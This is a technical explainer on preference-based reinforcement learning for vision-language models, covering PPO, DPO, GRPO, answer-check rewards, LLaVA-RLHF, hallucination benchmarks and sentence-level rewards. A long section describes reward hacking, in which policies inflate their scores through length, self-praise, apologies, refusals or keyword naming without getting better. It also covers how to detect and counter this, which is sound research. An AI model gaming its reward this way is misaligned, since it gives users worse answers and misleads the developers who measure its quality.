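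With $\lambda = 0$, the advantage is the change in the prediction from one step to the next, so the false sentence gets −0.8. This works only if the value model is accurate in the middle of an answer. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that this is hard to achieve when only the last token gets a score. LLaVA-RLHF's value model also started as a copy of the reward model, so if the reward model missed the error about the water, the prediction might not have fallen.

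With $\lambda = 1$, errors in the predictions make individual updates noisier but don't bias them on average. If answers that mention water tend to score lower, the false sentence will still become rarer over many steps. Sun and colleagues also normalized the advantages across each batch, so a sentence gains probability only if its advantage is above the batch average. Neither setting $\lambda = 1$ nor normalizing the advantages helps with an error that the reward model doesn't detect. Rewarding sentences or words separately makes it easier to assign credit, but it also requires detecting the error.

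### LLaVA-RLHF's training run

Sun and colleagues trained on questions from 50,000 conversations held out from LLaVA's data, 12,000 multiple-choice questions from the A-OKVQA dataset, and 10,000 yes/no questions from VQA-v2. They kept only the first question of each conversation, because later questions follow GPT-4 answers that may already contain hallucinations. They made four passes through the prompts in about 500 steps, with a KL coefficient of 0.1. InstructGPT's training used a coefficient of 0.02 and about eight sampled answers per prompt in total. The two coefficients aren't directly comparable, because the effect of the penalty depends on the scale of the reward model's scores.

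### What the training achieved

Labelers preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. Both figures include the benefit of supervised fine-tuning. InstructGPT won 73.4% of comparisons against a model of the same size with supervised fine-tuning alone, which better measures what the reward model and PPO added. These labelers had also supplied the training data, but a separate group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate.

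Training against the score also made the first PPO models worse than GPT-3 on some public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues call this an "alignment tax". They reduced it by continuing to train on GPT-3's original training text during PPO, with eight text examples for every sampled answer. Labelers liked the resulting models about as much as the first ones.

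Sun and colleagues reported results for LLaVA-RLHF on three general benchmarks. To help train the final models, they also showed the reward model image captions and used rule-based rewards and penalties.

| | 7B, demonstrations only | 7B, LLaVA-RLHF | 13B, demonstrations only | 13B, LLaVA-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Bench | 86.3 | 94.1 | 85.2 | 95.6 |
| MMBench | 52.1 | 51.4 | 57.5 | 60.1 |
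| POPE | 82.7 | 81.5 | 82.8 | 81.9 |

LLaVA-Bench measures the general quality of free-form answers. GPT-4, without seeing the images, rates each answer alongside a reference answer written by a text-only GPT-4, and the score is the ratio of the two ratings in percent. Most of the 7B model's gain came from complex reasoning questions, where its score rose from 95.0 to 109.5, above the reference answers. It gained about four points each on conversation and detailed description. Complex reasoning was also the only question type for which the training rewarded longer answers, and Sun and colleagues note that automatic judges may favor length. Some of the gain may therefore come from longer answers instead of better reasoning.

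MMBench has 2,974 multiple-choice questions covering 20 abilities. ChatGPT matches the model's answer to one of the options, which is then checked against an answer key. Even if all the questions count, the standard error is about 0.9 points, so the 7B model's drop of 0.7 points could be due to chance. The 13B model gained 2.6 points, which suggests that training against a preference score doesn't have to reduce general ability.

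POPE asks yes/no questions about whether an object is in the picture. Its main score, F1, combines how often a "yes" is correct with how many of the objects present get a "yes". After training, the 7B model's F1 fell by 1.2 points, but its average accuracy hardly changed, from 83.1% to 82.9%. The model had mainly become more cautious about saying that an object was there, answering "yes" to 41.8% of the questions, down from 47.1%. No people judged the answers on any of these three benchmarks, so the evidence that users would prefer LLaVA-RLHF's answers is weaker than it is for InstructGPT.

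### DPO

PPO with a learned reward uses four networks: the policy, the starting model, the reward model and the value model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train on comparisons with only the first two. Their method, DPO, starts from the exact solution to the objective that PPO pursues:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

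The best policy $\pi^*$ multiplies each of the starting model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the answer's score, and $Z(x)$ makes the results add up to 1. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, as in LLaVA-RLHF, scoring one point higher than another answer multiplies an answer's odds relative to that other answer by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. PPO probably stops far short of this optimum after 500 steps, so the short training may do as much as the penalty to keep the policy near its starting point.

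Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it sums over every possible answer. But the equation can be solved for the score:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the term with $Z(x)$ cancels. Putting the policy in place of $\pi^*$ gives a loss that needs no reward model:

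$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big), \qquad \Delta_i = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}$$

Here $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ are how much the log-probabilities of the preferred answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$ have changed since the start of training, and $\sigma$ is again the logistic function. If training has raised the log-probability of $y_w$ by 2 and lowered that of $y_l$ by 3, then with $\beta = 0.1$, the scaled difference $\beta(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)$ is 0.5, so the policy implies a 62% chance that a labeler prefers $y_w$. The next update pushes the two probabilities further apart, in proportion to the remaining 38%. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the model's output could degenerate.

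In the DPO paper's tests on text, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO on summaries and single-turn dialogue. It is also simpler to run because the policy doesn't need to write answers during training. However, DPO can train only on prompts that have comparisons, whereas LLaVA-RLHF trained a reward model on 10,000 comparisons and used it to score answers to 72,000 prompts. If other models wrote the answers in the comparisons, DPO's training data may also leave out the policy's own typical mistakes.

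Developers can sample new answers from the policy and have an AI judge choose the pairs, which reintroduces a scoring model outside the training loop. Yu and colleagues compared choosing pairs for Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B based only on whether the final answer was correct with using a judge that had a checklist for each question. The figures are accuracy in percent on questions about diagrams, charts and science.

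| Training | AI2D | ChartQA | M3CoT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1 | 82.3 | 77.0 | 81.1 |
| DPO, pairs chosen by final answer | 78.5 | 75.5 | 73.5 | 75.8 |
| DPO, pairs chosen by checklist | 86.0 | 83.0 | 79.1 | 82.7 |

Choosing preference pairs by correctness lowered the model's scores, even though these tests reward correct answers. Yu and colleagues argue that a right-or-wrong signal misses differences in reasoning, completeness and use of the image. For example, a response that misreads a chart but guesses the right answer can be preferred, and DPO then makes both the misreading and the guess more likely. The checklist brought a modest gain, but its main advantage was avoiding the drop in accuracy.

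### GRPO

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced for mathematics, keeps PPO's clipping but drops the value model. The policy writes $G$ answers to the same prompt, and the reward model scores them all. The advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose four descriptions of a photo score 1.2, 0.4, 0.0 and −0.4. The mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.59, so the advantages are 1.5, 0.2, −0.5 and −1.2. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If the best description contains a false sentence, GRPO reinforces that sentence as much as the true ones.

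Subtracting the mean removes any offset in the scores that varies from prompt to prompt. As Shao and colleagues note, this suits reward models, which learn from comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation is riskier. If four answers score 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49, their advantages are 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4, nearly as large as before. Updates can therefore be full-sized even when the answers are almost equal in quality, which is where the reward model's distinctions are least reliable.

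Dropping the value model saves a lot of memory, but, as Lambert observes, GRPO usually needs far more answers per prompt, since it calculates an answer's advantage only by comparing it with the others in its group. GRPO also usually moves the KL penalty from the reward into the loss, so the penalty doesn't affect the advantages.

| | InstructGPT | LLaVA-RLHF | DeepSeekMath | Yang and colleagues |
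|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | PPO | PPO | GRPO | GRPO |
| Value model | 6B | 13B | none | none |
| Answers compared per prompt | none | none | 64 | 4 |
| KL coefficient | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Yang and colleagues tested their reward model, which scores several answers in one pass, by using it to train Molmo2-4B with GRPO for 500 steps on 50,000 open-ended prompts. They compared the result with training against an ordinary reward model that scores each answer separately. GPT-4 judged all three tests, and higher scores are better.

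| Reward model | WildVision (win rate) | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench (hallucination) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.6 | 92.4 | 3.98 |
| Scores answers separately | 55.8 | 91.6 | 4.17 |
| Scores four answers together | 60.2 | 97.0 | 4.25 |

Joint scoring improved all three results and preserved performance on 24 standard benchmarks, while separate scoring lowered performance on several of those benchmarks. The separate-scoring row shows the best of four runs. In two of the four, the reward rose but the answers got worse.

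Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to comparing the answers directly. But GRPO already turns separate scores into comparisons by subtracting the group's mean, so joint scoring can help only by producing better scores. In their earlier tests with Molmo2-4B, joint scoring was about 11 points more accurate. The training settings also differed, as none of the four separate-scoring runs used the learning rate and KL coefficient of the joint-scoring run. The experiment shows that GRPO can work well with a preference reward model on open-ended image questions, but it is weaker evidence that joint scoring is more stable.

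### When a checkable answer can replace the reward model

A program can check the answers to some questions about images, such as how many boats are in a harbor or which bar in a chart is highest. In *HopChain* (2026), an answer gets a reward of 1 if it is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. *MIRL* (2026) combines the same kind of reward with GRPO's advantage formula. If four of 16 answers to the boat question are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of 1.7 and each wrong one gets −0.6. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the scores don't differ and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

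Training on checkable answers depends less on the KL penalty. *Controllable Exploration in Hybrid-Policy RLVR for Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2026) reports that recent implementations usually omit the penalty when training long reasoning, because the policy is expected to move far from its starting point. Unlike a learned reward model, an answer key stays reliable however much the policy's writing changes. But it covers only the final answer, so it doesn't show whether the policy used the picture or guessed.

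Many requests have no reference answer to check a response against. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) observes that experiments with verifiable rewards have mostly used answers of about ten words. In the InstructGPT data, classification and question answering made up about 18% of customers' prompts, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. A preference reward model can reward image descriptions, explanations and photo-based advice for qualities that no answer key covers.

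The choice of reward affects reasoning less than one might expect, at least with text. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO on 5,000 prompts each, changing only the prompts and the reward. MATH500 and AIME test mathematics. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure how often an AI judge prefers the model's open-ended answers to a reference model's.

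| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | AIME | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.6 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Math, answer check | 79.8 | 14.3 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Math, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| Half math with answer check, half chat with reward model | 81.0 | 14.1 | 46.5 | 76.3 |

Training on chat prompts scored by a reward model improved MATH500 scores almost as much as training on math prompts with an answer check, and it improved conversation far more. The math-trained model did slightly better on the hardest mathematics. The chat-trained model still led by 77.0 to 62.8 on a version of Arena-Hard that adjusts for length and formatting, so longer answers don't explain the gap in conversation.

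These results may not carry over to images. A text reward model receives the whole problem as text, while one that scores answers about a picture may miss what the picture shows or rely on the wording alone. An answer check is therefore safer for counting and chart reading when a reference answer exists. Developers can also combine an answer check with a reward model in one run, as Yin and colleagues did in the last row. LLaVA-RLHF was an early example with images. Of its 72,000 prompts, 22,000 had known answers, and correct responses to those prompts earned a bonus on top of the reward model's score.

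## Reward hacking and the factual checks added in LLaVA-RLHF

Early in training against a reward model, answers that score higher are usually better. Later, the policy may learn to produce kinds of answer that the reward model overrates. Raising the score this way, without improving the answers as people judge them, is called reward hacking. If training continues until true quality falls, researchers call it over-optimization. Both are examples of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

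### Why a rising score can lower quality

Tracking true quality throughout training would take a great many human labels, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model instead. This "gold" model, InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. Then they optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-N or PPO, and evaluated the results with the gold model.

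The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting model, these formulas fit the gold score $R$:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how soon the proxy's errors offset that improvement. The two methods have different constants. For best-of-N, quality peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Halving $\beta$ doubles both the height of the peak and the distance to it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

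Quality falls only if the relationship between score and quality changes as the policy moves away from the answers the reward model learned from. Random noise in the scores can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score equals true quality plus independent noise with the same variance, both normally distributed. An answer that scores 2 points above the mean is then expected to be 1 point better than the mean. Half of the apparent gain is noise, but higher-scoring answers are still better on average. The relationship can change if, for example, longer answers are better throughout the training comparisons and the reward model learns that longer is always better. The policy then writes answers longer than any in the comparisons, where the rule no longer holds. Gao and colleagues had seen this in other InstructGPT experiments, where policies wrote very long answers to questions that needed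 short ones.

Larger proxies reached a higher peak. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000, below which proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Quadrupling the number of comparisons brought a substantial improvement, but going through the same comparisons four times brought none. LLaVA-RLHF's 10,000 comparisons are well above this threshold, but the experiment's task involved no images, and the gold model's labels lacked the noise in human ones. Because the gold model defines quality, the experiment also leaves out labelers' misjudgments of what users want, which a policy can exploit too.

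Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far to optimize for a given amount of data. They had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label up to 300,000 pairs of text answers and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The achievable gain in quality grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence the policy is allowed. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the first term from 9.2 to 11.5, so the achievable gain grows by only 12%. With 10,000 comparisons, a KL divergence beyond about 9 adds risk without adding quality. The useful limit is lower if each comparison bears on only a fraction of the prompts. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-N and a direct reweighting of the policy's answers, not PPO, so these figures are a rough guide for a run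 like LLaVA-RLHF's.

### Tests on newer vision-language models

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-VL models to decide whether to answer or refuse questions about images, some harmless and some risky. Their rewards were written rules rather than models of human preference. The first rule scored only the form of the output and strongly favored refusals. The second also checked for keywords from a reference answer. The third added a keyword check for visual evidence and a penalty for hallucination. The figures are the percentage of answers to clear-cut questions that a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, classified as reward hacking.

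| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the output | 42.6 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 18.3 |
| With answer keywords | 25.5 | 16.6 | 14.5 | 11.9 |
| With visual keywords as well | 27.7 | 20.0 | 17.2 | 14.1 |

Larger models hacked the reward less, but size alone didn't prevent hacking. With the first reward, the judge still rated 54.9% of the 32B model's answers worse than the answers the model gave before reinforcement learning. Adding the visual check made hacking more common at every size, because a policy can earn credit from the check by naming objects without checking the image for them.

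On questions about charts, Yao and colleagues had a vision-language model check the visual evidence instead, and reward hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. Their conclusion that visual checks help only when reliable is plausible, but the task changed along with the checker, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. The judge also belongs to the same model family as the policies and may share some of their errors.

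### What went wrong in LLaVA-RLHF

Sun and colleagues encountered reward hacking in 2023, when their larger reward model improved general answer quality but did not reduce hallucination. They attribute this to the policy learning to write longer answers, which the reward model scored higher, rather than more accurate ones.

Text models behave similarly. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found in three settings that much of the reward gained in training came from longer answers. Longer image descriptions are also more likely to contain errors. If each sentence independently has a 10% chance of containing a false detail, the chance of at least one false detail is 27% in a three-sentence description and 57% in an eight-sentence one.

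The usual remedy for reward hacking at the time was to collect fresh comparisons of the policy's new answers. Sun and colleagues considered this too expensive and doubted it would help, since a reward model that can't see the picture clearly may not learn much from more labels. Instead, they gave the reward model more information about each picture.

### The factual checks

They call their method Factually Augmented RLHF. It changes the reward in four ways:

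1. **Captions and explanations.** For general questions, the reward model receives five human-written captions of the photo from the COCO dataset. For A-OKVQA questions, it receives three written explanations of the correct answer. Sun and colleagues retrained the reward model on the same comparisons with this text included, and they supplied the text again during PPO. The policy never receives it.
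2. **Correct choices.** On yes/no and multiple-choice questions, a correct answer earns 2 points and a wrong or irrelevant one earns none.
3. **Length.** The reward changes by a coefficient times the number of tokens divided by 896, the maximum length.
4. **Unfinished answers.** An incomplete answer loses 8 points.

The captions can help the reward model catch errors that it can't detect in the image. If all five describe a dog lying on dry sand, an answer that puts the dog in the sea should score lower. But short captions cover mainly the obvious contents of a photo. If they omit a small sign in the background, the reward model can't use them to check a claim about it, and a reward model that penalized every detail missing from the captions would penalize true ones too. The method also needs photos that people have already described.

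The length coefficient depends on the type of question. For a general question it is −10, so an answer that is 200 tokens longer loses

$$10 \times \frac{200}{896} = 2.2 \text{ points}$$

If the reward model's scores are added to the total without rescaling, the reward model must favor the longer answer at odds of $e^{2.2}$, or about nine to one, to offset the penalty. The paper mentions no such rescaling. It does describe normalizing the advantages, but that affects the score and the penalty equally.

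| Question type | Coefficient | Effect of 200 more tokens | Break-even odds from the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | −10 | −2.2 | 9 to 1 for the longer answer |
| Detailed description | −40 | −8.9 | about 7,500 to 1 for the longer answer |
| Complex reasoning | +2.5 | +0.6 | 1.7 to 1 for the shorter answer |

On this assumption, the penalty for descriptions nearly rules out extra length, however highly the reward model scores the added detail. For complex reasoning, length earns a bonus instead, so a longer answer gets the higher total even if the reward model scores the shorter one somewhat higher. Because this bonus never exceeds 2.5 points, the deduction for unfinished answers keeps the policy from lengthening its answers indefinitely.

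On a general question, the 2 points for a correct choice would offset the penalty for about 180 extra tokens. Developers have to set the relative weights of such rules by hand, and a policy can exploit a badly chosen weight just as it exploits a reward model, for instance by saying less to avoid errors.

### MMHal-Bench

Sun and colleagues built MMHal-Bench to measure hallucination in open-ended answers. It has 96 questions, one for each combination of eight question types and twelve kinds of object. The types include counting, comparison, spatial relations, full descriptions and questions about things that aren't in the picture. One question asks whether the jam on a slice of bread is strawberry, but the photo shows plain toast. The researchers chose questions that made the original 13-billion-parameter LLaVA hallucinate, so its score is low by design.

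GPT-4 grades the answers without seeing the images. It receives a list of the objects in the photo, the question, a human-written answer and the model's answer, and gives a rating from 0 to 6:

| | No hallucination | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Very informative, with good analysis | 6 | – |
| Very informative | 5 | 2 |
| Somewhat informative | 4 | 1 |
| Not informative | 3 | 0 |

The benchmark yields an average rating and a hallucination rate, the share of answers rated below 3. The average combines informativeness with accuracy, so making a vague false answer detailed raises its rating from 0 to 2, although it still contains a hallucination. Short or evasive answers can also do well, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, because an uninformative answer without false claims gets a 3 and doesn't count as a hallucination.

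Sun and colleagues report that GPT-4 agreed with people 94% of the time on whether an answer contained a hallucination. The answers came from two models, which by GPT-4's count hallucinated on 84% and 61% of the 96 questions. A judge that always said "hallucination" would therefore have agreed with people about 72% of the time. GPT-4 did much better, but an error rate of 6% still amounts to about six of the questions.

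### Whether the checks reduced hallucination

With the factual checks, the 7-billion-parameter policy's average rating rose from 1.8 to 2.1. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that the checks effectively reduce hallucination, but the hallucination rates don't support that conclusion.

| Model | Average rating | Hallucination rate | Questions with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, original LLaVA | 1.55 | 0.76 | 73 |
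| 7B, better demonstrations | 1.76 | 0.67 | 64 |
| 7B, LLaVA-RLHF | 2.05 | 0.68 | 65 |
| 13B, original LLaVA | 1.11 | 0.84 | 81 |
| 13B, better demonstrations | 2.43 | 0.55 | 53 |
| 13B, LLaVA-RLHF | 2.53 | 0.57 | 55 |

The last column is calculated from the rates and the 96 questions. After reinforcement learning, the 7B model hallucinated on one more question and the 13B model on two more. Those differences are far too small to show that training made hallucination worse. The standard error of each rate is about 5 percentage points, so the test could also have missed a modest improvement. Better demonstrations reduced the number of hallucinated answers by 9 for the 7B model and 28 for the 13B model, though the 13B figure is inflated because the questions were designed to make the original 13B model fail.

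The average rating probably rose because the answers became more informative. For the 7B model, almost all of the net gain came from questions asking for comparisons or full descriptions and from the mixed category, which includes reading text. Its rating on questions about absent objects, which most directly test whether a model invents things, fell from 2.08 to 1.83. The 13B model's rating on those questions rose from 1.75 to 2.67, but each type has only 12 questions, so neither change is strong evidence.

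Even the gain in the average is uncertain. If single ratings have a standard deviation of about 2 points, which is plausible on this scale, the standard error of an average is 0.2. The original 7B LLaVA also averages 1.3 in the ablation, which compares versions of the method, but 1.55 in the detailed results, a difference nearly as large as the gain credited to the checks.

The ablation also can't show which check mattered, because it adds the captions, the correctness bonus and the length and completeness terms together. The length term alone might have produced the gain by removing sentences that contained made-up details. The paper gives no hallucination rate for the run without the checks. Plain RLHF may have increased hallucination, in which case the checks prevented that increase without improving on the fine-tuned model.

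Another experiment suggests that the reward model remained weak even with captions. Sun and colleagues used it to discard the worst 30%, 50% or 70% of LLaVA's training examples and fine-tuned a model on the rest. General quality rose only slightly, from 81.0 to between 81.2 and 81.8, and the hallucination score stayed about the same. They suggest this may be partly because the reward model's ability is limited.

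A clearer test would compare runs with no checks, captions only, written rules only, and both. It would also need several times as many questions to detect a five-point drop in the hallucination rate.

### Signs of hacking during training

Developers can't detect reward hacking from the reward curve alone, because the reward rises whether or not the policy is hacking it. They have to compare the curve with measurements that the policy isn't trained to improve.

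| Measurement | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Blind human comparisons with an earlier version | The score rises but the win rate stalls or falls |
| A second reward model, not used in training | Its score stops following the first one's |
| Answer length | Answers grow although the questions are the same |
| KL divergence | It keeps growing while human judgments stay flat |
| Stock phrases | Apologies, refusals or self-praise become common |

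Useful training can lengthen answers and increase KL divergence, so these changes are suspicious only when human judgments don't improve along with them. *ODIN* (2024) recommends comparing training runs by plotting quality scores against answer length, because long, well-formatted answers can fool human evaluators as well as AI judges. People spot-checking answers about images should therefore verify individual claims against the picture as well as choose the better answer. With 200 comparisons, the standard error of a win rate is 3.5 percentage points, so the check can detect a large decline but not a small one.

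Reward hacking can also take forms other than longer answers. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) shows policies that became overly cautious or gave rambling answers to simple questions about cacti and Christmas.

Yao and colleagues propose a more direct measure. They select the prompts on which the trained policy earns a higher reward than the fine-tuned model did, and count how often the new answer is a case of reward hacking. If hacking is more common among these answers than among all answers, the gains in reward are concentrated on bad answers. The measure needs a judge more reliable than the reward, but a few hundred human judgments could be enough.

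### Remedies

The simplest remedy for reward hacking is early stopping, which ends training near the point where people most prefer the model's answers, even if the reward model would score a later version higher. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty worked much like early stopping and didn't produce better answers at a given distance from the starting model. They caution that this result may depend on their settings.

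**Fresh comparisons.** If a policy covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with the reward model retrained on fresh comparisons before each, Gao and colleagues estimate that the final quality rises by

$$\beta\, d \log k$$

Each doubling of the number of stages adds the same amount, so going from one stage to two helps as much as going from four to eight. The estimate assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same at every stage. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise reports that retraining slows over-optimization but brings smaller gains each time.

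Developers may be able to penalize a habit directly once they can name it. Some of the LLaVA-RLHF researchers had built a text reward model, described in *SALMON* (2023), that takes written principles as input. Adding one sentence of self-praise to the worse answers cut the model's accuracy from 72.1% to 17.3%. Adding a principle against commenting on one's own answer raised accuracy on those pairs to 89.8%. This works only for faults that someone has noticed, and fixing one symptom may leave the cause in place. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that correcting for length in DPO didn't fix over-optimization and may have made it worse. In the same experiments, answer quality under DPO showed a similar rise and fall, so removing the separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem.

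Developers can train an ensemble of reward models and lower the reward when their scores differ, which makes it harder to exploit an error that only one of them makes. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) cites earlier research in which ensembles reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it. Errors that all the members share can still be exploited, so an ensemble for vision-language models should include different image encoders. Reward models built on the same encoder will tend to miss the same details.

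## Scoring sentences and words instead of whole answers

When a long answer gets a single score, one false phrase counts against all the accurate ones around it. Researchers have therefore tried dense feedback in the stricter sense, scoring each sentence, phrase or word. This requires more detailed labels, which have come from people, other AI models and lists of the objects in each picture.

### Labels from people

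*Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (Gunjal, Yin and Bas, 2024) introduces M-HalDetect, a dataset of 16,000 descriptions that the vision-language model InstructBLIP wrote for 4,000 photos. Ten annotators marked each stretch of text as accurate, inaccurate or analysis, meaning a subjective remark such as one about the "vibrancy of urban life".

Gunjal and colleagues trained reward models on these labels by replacing InstructBLIP's output layer with a classifier. The classifier labels each sentence at its last token, and a sentence counts as inaccurate if any part of it is. It classified 79.2% of sentences correctly. A version that classified shorter segments reached 83.9%, but the researchers supplied the segment boundaries, which aren't available for a new answer.

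The two-class reward model gave very high scores to analysis, so selecting descriptions by its score would have favored commentary over facts. Gunjal and colleagues therefore made analysis a third class and chose the sampled description with the highest average sentence score. People then checked the chosen descriptions of 50 new photos. Excluding analysis, 29% of the words in InstructBLIP's ordinary descriptions were inaccurate, compared with 13% in the highest-scoring of 64 samples. Using the same reward model to choose among 16 samples from another model, mPLUG-Owl, cut its rate from 52% to 29%.

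They also trained InstructBLIP directly on the marked segments, using a variant of DPO that needs no pairs. For a segment $y$ and everything before it, $x$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\left(\pm\,\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)$$

with a plus sign for accurate segments and a minus sign for inaccurate ones. This cut the share of inaccurate words to 17% when the loss ignored analysis. When it treated analysis as bad, the share stayed at 30%. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that this is because InstructBLIP often ends a description with a remark. Discouraging the remark makes the description continue, and the model runs out of accurate things to mention.

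They noticed that the trained model's descriptions had become slightly more generic. They also didn't compare their reward models with one that scores whole descriptions, so the results show that sentence labels help, but not that they help more than ordinary comparisons.

In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) had labelers rewrite false segments instead of only marking them, so the data shows what the model should have written. The labelers corrected answers that a model called Muffin gave to about 1,400 prompts. The answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrections. Objects accounted for 41% of the corrections, positions for 20% and numbers for 17%.

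Each original answer and its corrected version form a preference pair. Yu, Yao and colleagues trained on these pairs with a dense form of DPO that gives the corrected segments more weight. It replaces the log-probability of an answer with

$$\log\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{i\in u}\log p(y_i\mid x,y_{<i}) + \gamma\sum_{i\in c}\log p(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})\right]$$

where $u$ is the set of unchanged tokens, $c$ the set of tokens in corrected segments, and $N = |u| + \gamma|c|$ keeps long answers from gaining an advantage. They set $\gamma$ to 5. If 8 of an answer's 64 tokens belong to corrected segments, those 8 tokens get 42% of the weight instead of 12.5%.

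People then checked the models' answers to 146 questions. The table shows the percentage of answers with at least one hallucination of any type.

| Training | Answers with a hallucination |
|---|---|
| None (Muffin) | 74.7 |
| Fine-tuning on VQAv2, a set of short questions with human answers | 65.1 |
| The same, then plain DPO on the corrections | 57.5 |
| The same, then dense DPO on the corrections | 55.5 |

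Half of the improvement came from ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and most of the rest came from the corrections. Giving extra weight to corrected segments made a difference of only three answers, which could easily be chance. The often-quoted 34.8% reduction covers only hallucinated objects, which fell from 33.6% of answers to 21.9%.

The extra weight may have added little because plain DPO already focuses on the edits when the two answers are otherwise identical. Both answers have the same words up to the first correction, so the probabilities of those words cancel in the DPO loss.

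Training on 200 of these corrected answers reduced hallucination about as much as training on 2,200 of LLaVA-RLHF's comparisons. This suggests that a correction contains much more information than a comparison, but the corrections also had the advantage of fixing Muffin's own mistakes, whereas the comparisons involved answers from a different model.

Yu, Yao and colleagues argue that editing an answer keeps differences in style out of the data. The experiments on text-only shortcuts cast doubt on this, because a reward model given no images could still pick the corrected answer in about 85% of RLHF-V's pairs. On LLaVA-Bench, the training raised Muffin's score for conversation from 89.3 to 93.1, but lowered its scores for detailed description from 79.7 to 75.3 and for complex reasoning from 97.7 to 91.6.

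### Labels from AI models

Marking up text by hand is slow, so Jing and Du (2024), in *FGAIF*, had AI models do it:

1. They sample answers from the policy and split them into subsentences.
2. ChatGPT breaks each subsentence into simple facts about which objects exist, what their attributes are and how they relate to one another.
3. LLaVA 1.5, a vision-language model, checks each fact against the picture. Jing and Du expect it to hallucinate less in these short checks than in long answers.
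4. They train three reward models on the results, one each for objects, attributes and relations. A subsentence counts as false for a category if any of its facts in that category is false.

During PPO, the policy receives a reward at the end of every subsentence, equal to the negative of a weighted sum of the three reward models' hallucination predictions. The policy has the same 7-billion-parameter design as the smaller LLaVA-RLHF model. The table shows the policy's results on MMHal-Bench with different rewards.

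| Reward | Average rating | Hallucination rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 1.76 | 67 |
| One reward model for the whole answer | 2.41 | 60 |
| Three reward models for each subsentence | 3.09 | 36 |
| The same, without the object model | 2.31 | 56 |
| The same, without the attribute model | 2.56 | 45 |
| The same, without the relation model | 2.64 | 44 |

The difference between 60% and 36% is 23 of the 96 questions, more than three standard errors. Jing and Du attribute it to finer feedback, but they changed both the number of reward models and the length of text that each score covers. Without the object model, most of the gain disappeared, even though the policy still got a reward for every subsentence. What the reward models check therefore seems to matter at least as much as how often they score.

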